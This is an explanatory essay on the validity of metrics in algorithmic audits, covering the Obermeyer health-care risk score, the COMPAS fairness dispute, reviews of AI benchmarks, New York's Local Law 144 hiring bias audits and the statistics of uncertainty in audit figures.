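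A metric lacks discriminant validity if it tracks a concept other than the one it is meant to measure. To test for this, the auditor should hold need constant and check whether the metric still varies with something it shouldn't reflect. The $1,801 gap between equally ill patients is one such result. Jacobs and Wallach instead cite the fact that only 18% of the patients selected for the programmes were Black. This is weak evidence on its own, because Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample.

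To test criterion validity, an auditor checks whether the metric predicts a criterion (predictive validity) or agrees with one measured at the same time (concurrent validity). A criterion is an outcome or standard she can observe directly, and her choice of criterion can decide the result. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who used cost as her criterion would have found almost nothing wrong. If she had used health, she would have found that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the difference in diabetes alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

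External validity is how well a result holds in other settings. The simplest test is to repeat the analysis at another hospital, in another year or with other types of patient. After the researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on almost 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Since all of these patients had commercial insurance, the replication did not test other groups.

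Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the metric, including whether they start to game it. Some theorists would keep consequences out of the definition of validity, but an audit meant to hold someone to account can hardly ignore them. The auditor can compare who would gain and lose under different metrics. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the patients above the 97th percentile:

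| What the model predicted | Black share of top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each of the three is a plausible measure of who should get help, yet the Black share of the top group is nearly twice as high under the last as under the first. The manufacturer and the researchers later tried predicting a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, without changing the model's other inputs or how it was trained.

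In a simulation, the study's researchers raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally healthy. None of the retrained models came close to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, wrongly attribute the increase to a closer measure of need, but they are right that the original model was "competently predicting the wrong thing".

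### Validity belongs to a claim

The same score can support one claim and fail to support another. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against certifying a metric or benchmark as valid and then using it everywhere. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Their framework therefore starts with the claim. The auditor writes it down and asks whether it is about a criterion or a construct. She then compares it with what she has measured:

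- If she measured the very criterion that the claim is about, she mainly needs content and external validity. Her sample must cover the relevant cases, and the result must hold where people will rely on it.
- If the claim is about a different criterion, she also needs criterion validity, which means evidence that the one predicts the other.
- If the claim is about a construct, she needs all of this and construct validity too, including convergent and discriminant evidence.

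Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to show that broader claims about a model need more evidence. If a model scores highly, it is fairly safe to claim that it can answer such questions, since experts wrote them, although some subfields may be missing. To claim that it can answer graduate-level science questions in general, an auditor needs more, such as evidence that GPQA scores predict results on real graduate exams. A claim that the model can reason in general also requires ruling out that it did well through memory and subject knowledge.

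The health-care score also supports some claims and not others. It predicts next year's costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but patients with the same score are not equally ill. The health systems wanted the score to identify the patients who would benefit most from the programme, which the study didn't test. They assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. Testing that assumption would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme. Training the model to predict chronic conditions brings patients with the same score closer to being equally ill, but it doesn't show which patients would benefit most.

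A criterion can be harder to distinguish from a construct than the framework suggests. The makers of COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts, defined recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Arrests are observable, so a claim about rearrest concerns a criterion. But police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people, so an auditor who labels the column "reoffended" is making a broader claim than the arrest data can support.

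### Why fairness metrics conflict

Even if everyone agrees on what a model should predict, the auditor still has to choose a fairness metric, and some reasonable metrics are incompatible. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, made this widely known. ProPublica objected that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than White defendants, and wrongly labelled White defendants low-risk more often. It wanted equal error rates across groups, or error-rate balance. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants labelled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, a property called predictive parity.

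Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two demands conflict whenever the groups have different base rates. The proof uses four quantities, all calculated within one group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
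- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool labels high-risk.

They are connected by an identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool labels 400 of them high-risk. Since 80% of its high-risk labels are correct, it also mislabels 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, so the FPR is 20%. In the second group the base rate is 20%. The tool labels 160 of the 200 reoffenders high-risk and mislabels 40 of the other 800 people, so the FPR is 5%. People who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second, although a high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both.

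The designers could bring the first group's FPR down to 5%, but this would change either the PPV or the share of reoffenders the tool catches. If the tool still caught 400 reoffenders and mislabelled only 25 people, its PPV in that group would rise to 94%, and a high-risk label would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. If the PPV stayed at 0.8, the tool could catch only 100 of the 500 reoffenders. The conflict would disappear if predictions were perfect or the base rates were equal. In the COMPAS data, the recorded recidivism rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, that difference alone would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

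If "positive" means a prediction of default, the bank's wrongful rejection rates of 12% and 4% in the two groups are false positive rates. The model could have equal PPV and FNR in both groups and still produce this gap if the odds of default were three times as high in the first group, for instance with default rates of about 14% and 5%. A creditworthy applicant in the first group would then be three times as likely to be rejected as one in the second, even though the bank might call its model fair because PPV and FNR are equal.

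Jacobs and Wallach conclude that such disputes are about values, although people argue them in mathematical terms. Predictive parity matters to a judge or lender who wants a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while error-rate balance matters to people affected by the errors. Someone who cares mainly about access to jobs might reject both and use the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. Calculations can show the drawbacks of each choice, but someone still has to decide which drawbacks are acceptable.

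Some metrics still suit a particular audit better than others. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health at equal scores because the programme was supposed to serve the patients with the greatest health needs. An auditor can likewise defend a metric by citing the system's stated purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu would go further by having audits record who chose that purpose and what alternatives they considered, since a system's objective is already a policy choice. They accept that legislators, courts and affected communities, rather than auditors, should make such choices. At the least, the auditor should explain her choice of metric and report the results for the main alternatives, so that the regulator can see how the results depend on that choice.

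The base rates in the identity also come from arrest records, which may not measure reoffending accurately. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing rather than reoffending. A tool could then satisfy predictive parity for arrests but not for crimes. No fairness metric that uses those records can correct this by itself.

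### What reviews of benchmarks found

Auditors often use existing benchmarks, partly to save time. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how carefully researchers build them. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting those that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

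Benchmark developers often chose test questions for convenience. About 12% of the benchmarks used only material that was easy to obtain, and another 27% used some. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it handles harder numbers. The percentages in the review are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately.

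Metrics for ethical principles have similar gaps. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers. Nearly half concerned fairness, and 87.5% of those assessed the model or its output. Far fewer assessed how people, such as the bank's loan officers or the hospital's doctors, use a system. Many measures also lacked guidance on what value should count as unacceptable.

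A shared name can hide the fact that two metrics measure different things. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and recorded how each calculates its scores. Some of the differences are large:

| Name | In one benchmark | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct short answers to factual questions | Compliance with explicit rules |
| Safety score | Never revealing forbidden information | A weighted score for medical safety |
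| Refusal rate | Refusing harmful requests, which is good | Refusing safe requests, which is bad |
| Attack success rate | Every successful attack counts | Repeated uses of one strategy count once |

Solanke didn't count how often such clashes occur, so the catalogue shows only that they exist. An auditor can guard against them by reporting the formula, the judge and the unit of analysis next to every score. She should also check how a benchmark combines its parts. If a model protects secrets in 80% of cases and helps authorised users in 80%, it may do both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of paired cases. One benchmark in the catalogue, NESSiE, therefore reports the joint rate, which a model can't raise by refusing everything.

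In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks because of problems with scores or formatting, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank models similarly, but for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often weak and sometimes negative.

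BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore improve a model's BBQ accuracy by making it better at reasoning, without changing how it treats men and women elsewhere.

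The scoring method also mattered. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if both used an automated judge than if both measured the same concept. Benchmarks that use such judges may therefore agree for reasons that have little to do with safety. A weak correlation between benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad, because safety may consist of several properties that vary independently, and good benchmarks for different properties would then disagree. An auditor who finds a weak correlation needs to read the questions, as Desai and colleagues did with BBQ, before deciding what it means.

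### Is full validation too slow and costly?

An auditor with three weeks and a fixed fee can't run six validity studies for every metric. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) lists feasibility, including time, cost and the burden on evaluators, as a criterion of good measurement alongside validity. Jacobs and Wallach concede that the checks can be time-consuming, and Wallach and colleagues agree that adopting their framework will be a lot of work. Desai and colleagues' analysis took about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips. Validation is also never finished, because a new use or group of users can always raise new doubts.

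An auditor rarely needs full validation. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the possible harm, so a claim about medical triage needs stringent tests and independent replication, while a claim about a puzzle game needs much less. Narrower claims also need less evidence. If the auditor can't show that a score measures fairness, she may still be able to report the bank's error rates for a stated group and period. She can also start by testing for the failure most likely to overturn her conclusion. For the health-care software, comparing the illnesses of Black and White patients with equal scores was enough to expose the problem.

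Because Desai and colleagues released their data, the developer of a new benchmark can run a subset of the same models on it and compare the rankings at fairly low cost. Writing down a definition also costs little. Wallach and colleagues say it doesn't require hiring social scientists, although they advise consulting experts when the stakes are high.

This reply works less well when the main obstacle is access to data. Comparing illnesses was simple once the researchers had risk scores, insurance claims and medical records for the same patients, but outsiders seldom get all three. Narrowing the claim may not help a regulator either, if the legal test is whether a system discriminates and the auditor can only report how it scored on a benchmark. The auditor should then report that the evidence doesn't settle the legal question, and say what data would.

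## One metric in practice: New York's hiring bias audits

New York City sets the fairness metric that auditors of hiring software must use. The city's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. When enforcement began in July 2023, New York became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must publish the results, so outsiders can trace one metric from the statute to the figures on company websites.

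### From the statute to a formula

Before using such a tool, an employer must post a summary of the latest audit and the date it started using the tool. At least ten business days in advance, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

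The statute requires the audit to test for "disparate impact" by sex, race and ethnicity, but it contains no formula. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, supplied one. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a rate for each of two kinds of tool:

- If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward in the hiring process.
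- If the tool scores people, she calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample.

She then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get its impact ratio. She does this for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The law doesn't require her to look at age or disability.

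The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But DCWP doesn't approve auditors, and the employer or vendor usually hires and pays them, so most are contracted auditors rather than independent ones in the stricter sense. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

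The law sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need not take "any specific actions" whatever the audit finds. Under this law, an employer may publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

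Many readers will compare that figure with the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example is exactly four-fifths. If the tool had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove discrimination, and a higher ratio doesn't protect an employer from being sued. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule, but it requires the calculation used to apply it.

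### What the ratio leaves out

DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* include a sound objection that bias cannot be reduced to an impact ratio, and that an auditor must also consider whether the scores are valid. The bank auditor's error rates of 12% and 4% covered only creditworthy applicants, whereas the impact ratio counts everyone who applied. A low ratio may therefore reflect a difference in qualifications, and women may have had to be better qualified than men to get through even when the ratio is 1.

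The ratio also doesn't measure whether the pool of applicants is itself skewed. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (2024), imagine an employer that hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates. Both groups are hired at the same rate, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. Two of the three work for a company that sells a rival auditing method, but the arithmetic is right. The city's rules make the problem worse by letting an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Two women among 102 candidates are just under that limit, so the audit could omit them. The law also exempts software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, even though such software can determine who is in the pool.

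For tools that give scores, using the median as the cutoff is also a problem, because few employers interview exactly the top half of their applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33.

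Totals can hide gaps within a company's hiring too. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. If everyone else was a man, the impact ratio is about 0.93. But the ratio was 0.786 when employers shortlisted people for mid-salary jobs. The paper concludes that an audit under New York's law would have cleared the system. This slightly understates what the law covers, because the city counts people as selected if they move forward at the stage where the tool is used, not only if they are hired. Even so, an auditor could have missed the gap by pooling jobs at all salaries, which the rules allow.

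### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports by eleven auditing firms. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of position. The team found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to one industry report.

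In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, but an audit can contain many ratios, which makes a low one more likely. DCWP's worked example has 23, for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and 14 combinations, and some of the groups are so small that chance alone could produce a low ratio. When Gerchick and colleagues treated the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both as separate results, 23% of the results included a ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from the breakdown by sex alone. In 41% of the results with a low ratio, the tool had favoured White applicants over a non-White group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The rest showed no clear pattern.

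In 54% of the audits, at least one reported ratio was above 1. This should be impossible, because the city's formula divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which combined data in a way that sometimes gave the comparison group a lower rate than another group. This can make a tool look better than it is. If the highest selection rate is 60% and a third group's rate is 42%, that group's ratio should be 0.70. An auditor who compares it with a group selected at 50% will report 0.84.

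A high ratio can also be bad for a group. Two tools in the collection flagged applicants for suspected plagiarism or for problems in images taken of them, so being "selected" counted against the applicant. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of ratios.

About 75% of the reports used historical data, meaning records of the tool at work. The rules let employers pool these records, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer that already uses the tool has to contribute its own data, but the rules set no minimum amount. Suppose one employer's tool advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. The employer pools its records with those of other firms, where the tool advanced 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The pooled rates are 50.9% and 48.2%, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.95. Readers of the real audits often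 couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports that seemed to include results from the same analyses.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules permit when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined that phrase or set a standard for the test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. In a large enough sample, random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 however biased the tool is. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

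Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One audit relied entirely on test data, yet its dashboard marked every result green, for "clear". Another auditor said tools had "passed", even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Readers would have had trouble checking such verdicts, because 62% of the audits didn't make clear which job the tool was for. In 86%, the team could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

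### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits it was unknown for far more applicants than it was known for. The rules require auditors to exclude these applicants from the calculation and publish how many there were. DCWP forbids the use of inferred demographic data, so employers can't guess the missing information, for instance from people's names.

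Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Return to the 100 men and 100 women, and add 20 applicants who didn't state their sex. The women's selection rate would be lowest if all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, which gives 40/120, or 33%. It would be highest if all 20 were women and the tool advanced them all, which gives 60/120, or 50%. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0, where the published figure is 0.8. In general, if x applicants are unknown,

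selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

where "applied" and "selected" count the known members of the group. To get bounds on the impact ratio, the team divided both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they held fixed. Strictly, the men's rate would change too if some of the 20 were men, but in this example the lower bound would only fall from 0.667 to 0.664.

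DCWP's own worked example shows how quickly the bounds widen for small groups. It leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 lacked the relevant information, the bounds are as follows:

| Group | Advanced by the tool | Published ratio | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 555 of 1,181 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.17 |
| Black applicants | 170 of 390 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1.27 |
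| Native American or Alaska Native applicants | 18 of 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.78 |

An upper bound above 1 means the group might really have had the highest selection rate, in which case the other groups' ratios would need recalculating.

In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants' groups were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. This assumes that all the unknown applicants could belong to whichever group is being considered, which Gerchick and colleagues admit is unlikely. They also tried assuming that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. In the example, ten of the 20 unknown applicants would then be women, and the ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91. Across the real audits, the share of lower bounds below 0.8 falls to 28%. The team doubted this assumption too, after reviewing research on how employers collect demographic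 data. For instance, people who expect discrimination might be less willing to state their race.

The 28% and 70% figures are shares of published ratios that could be below 0.8, each under a different assumption about the missing applicants. Neither estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule. The gap between them shows how much a conclusion depends on an assumption that readers can't test using the published audits.

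Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of the unknown applicants. This would help, but perhaps less than hoped. Suppose the tool advanced nine of the 20. If all 20 were women, the women's rate would be 49/120 and the impact ratio 0.82, well above the earlier lower bound. But if the nine were men and the 11 rejected applicants were women, the ratio would still be 0.67. The only real solution is to get more applicants to state their sex and race.

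### Null compliance

The published audits may also be unrepresentative. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker would. In late 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

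These figures don't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. For example, the law covers an employer that gives a software score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, but not one that weights them equally. Outsiders can't see these weights. An employer without a published audit may also have no such tool, be unaware of the law, or have commissioned an audit and withheld it.

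Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an investigator finds no evidence of compliance but can't call it non-compliance because she doesn't know whether the law applies. Researchers can therefore count the employers that have complied, but can't calculate the compliance rate among employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied when the team contacted them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

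Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, and no federal rule shields an employer that publishes one. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the city's law at $547,500 a year, if each day counts as one violation. A federal or private lawsuit can cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

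Some employers appear to have made this choice. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The interviews are secondhand evidence about audits that nobody else can inspect, and Wright and colleagues say their data can't prove selective publication. Still, selective publication seems a better explanation for so few low ratios than almost every tool in use being even-handed.

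The reports can also leave out the impact ratios of small groups. Under the 2% rule, auditors omitted 20% of the ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups. In DCWP's example of a selection tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, and the tool advanced seven of the 17. They make up less than 1% of the sample, so an auditor could omit their ratio. The auditor would still have to publish their number and selection rate, and a reader could calculate the ratio from those.

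### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

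DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how employers posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, so the number of actual violations may be lower. But the review covered only companies with published audits, so it could not have caught an employer that ignored the law entirely.

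DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted many of the audits with impossible ratios. They expect enforcement to become more structured.

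The city's leadership changed soon afterwards. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a mayor and commissioner eager to use the department's powers, but their first orders, in January 2026, dealt with hidden fees and subscription traps. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) has since required a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still named the Comptroller's audit as the development under Local Law 144 that employers should know about.

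### The case for publishing anyway

The law has still made some information public. The EEOC would normally see an employer's selection rates only after somebody complained, and a rejected candidate would probably never see them. Local Law 144 puts some of these rates on public websites, along with the number of people behind each one. Gerchick and colleagues needed those counts to calculate their bounds and to notice that some published rates didn't match the counts. After public comments, DCWP's final rules added a requirement to report the number of applicants of unknown sex or race, and this requirement exposed the largest weakness in the audits.

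The published audits have also helped hold the regulator to account. DCWP got its list of 32 companies from researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had tracked down the audits. The Comptroller could then compare the department's conclusions with public documents.

Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Whether dropping the tools reduces discrimination is unclear, because no law requires employers to publish the same figures for human recruiters. A job seeker who finds an impact ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether she would do better if a person read her application.

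The defence is strongest for employers that publish their audits and hardly applies to the others. Job seekers have no easy way to identify either group, because the city keeps no central collection of audits and some employers replace last year's report with the new one at the same web address. Both teams of researchers recommend a public repository. Wright and colleagues would also extend the law to any system that reduces a candidate's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. That would remove most of the uncertainty about who has to publish, but it would not make the published ratios more accurate.

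## How much uncertainty an audit number carries

In the hiring example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Even if every applicant's sex were known, another 200 applicants would probably give a different ratio, because chance affects who applies. This variation doesn't matter if the auditor only wants to describe these 200 people, but a regulator usually wants to know how the tool treats applicants in general. So before comparing the ratio with a threshold, the auditor has to estimate how far it might be from the ratio she would get with unlimited data.

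### An interval for the impact ratio

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For ratios, the calculation is easier on a log scale. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 describe the same imbalance in opposite directions, and on that scale they are equally far from parity.

Suppose a tool selects x of n applicants, so the selection rate is p = x/n. The variance of p from sample to sample is p(1−p)/n. A small change in p changes ln p by about 1/p times as much, so the variance of ln p is approximately

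p(1−p)/n × 1/p² = 1/x − 1/n

The log of the impact ratio is the difference between the two groups' logs. Since the groups contain different people, their variances add up, and the standard error is the square root of the sum:

SE = √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = √0.025 = 0.158

The log of 0.8 is −0.223. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.533 to 0.087, which converts back to a ratio between 0.59 and 1.09. The tool might select women at well under four-fifths of the men's rate, or it might slightly favour them, so the data establish neither a violation nor compliance.

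| Women advanced | Men advanced | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 400 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 4,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

A hundred times as much data makes the interval about ten times narrower. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the auditor can rule out equal selection rates, but she still can't tell which side of 0.8 the true ratio is on. A verdict is easier to reach when the true ratio is further from 0.8. If it were 0.9, and the tool advanced half of the men, she would need about 1,260 applicants in each group for an 80% chance that the whole interval lies above 0.8. Small groups have much wider intervals. In the city's worked example, the tool advanced seven of 17 Native American women, and the interval for their ratio would run from just over half to almost twice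 the published figure.

The right formula for the standard error also depends on where the randomness comes from. A pricing algorithm usually quotes the same customer the same premium every time, so the only randomness is in which customers the auditor samples. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that auditors often use regression formulas that treat the gap between the actual price and a simple model's prediction as random noise. In quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, this made standard errors too large or too small by a factor of up to 2.6.

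The mistake mattered most when Huang and Hooker tested for proxy discrimination, in which a factor used to set prices stands in for race. The test compares the factor's apparent effect on price with and without race in the regression. Both estimates use the same prices, so they tend to move together, but the standard formula treats them as independent and overstates the uncertainty in their difference. The test flagged no insurers with the standard formula and 16 with the corrected one. The data covered a single driver profile, and the insurance industry disputed the measure of risk, so Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration of the method, not a verdict on any insurer.

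### Rare failures

An auditor who sees no failures can't use the usual formulas. When the observed failure rate p is 0, the variance p(1−p)/n is also 0, so she would report a failure rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty.

Instead, she can ask how high the true failure rate could be before a clean record became very unlikely. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

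(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If an auditor runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the p that solves (1−p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

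### When trials are not independent

These formulas assume that each trial provides new information. Suppose the auditor got her 1,000 clean trials by running 50 prompts 20 times each. If the model always treats a given prompt the same way, she has only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

Related questions cause a milder version of this problem. A reading test may ask 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get many of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a standard remedy from the social sciences to language model evaluations. A clustered standard error starts with the ordinary one and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

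SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all such pairs, counted in both orders

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two questions about the same passage, and s̄ is the average score on the whole test. If the model scores below average on both questions, or above average on both, the product is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary formula is adequate.

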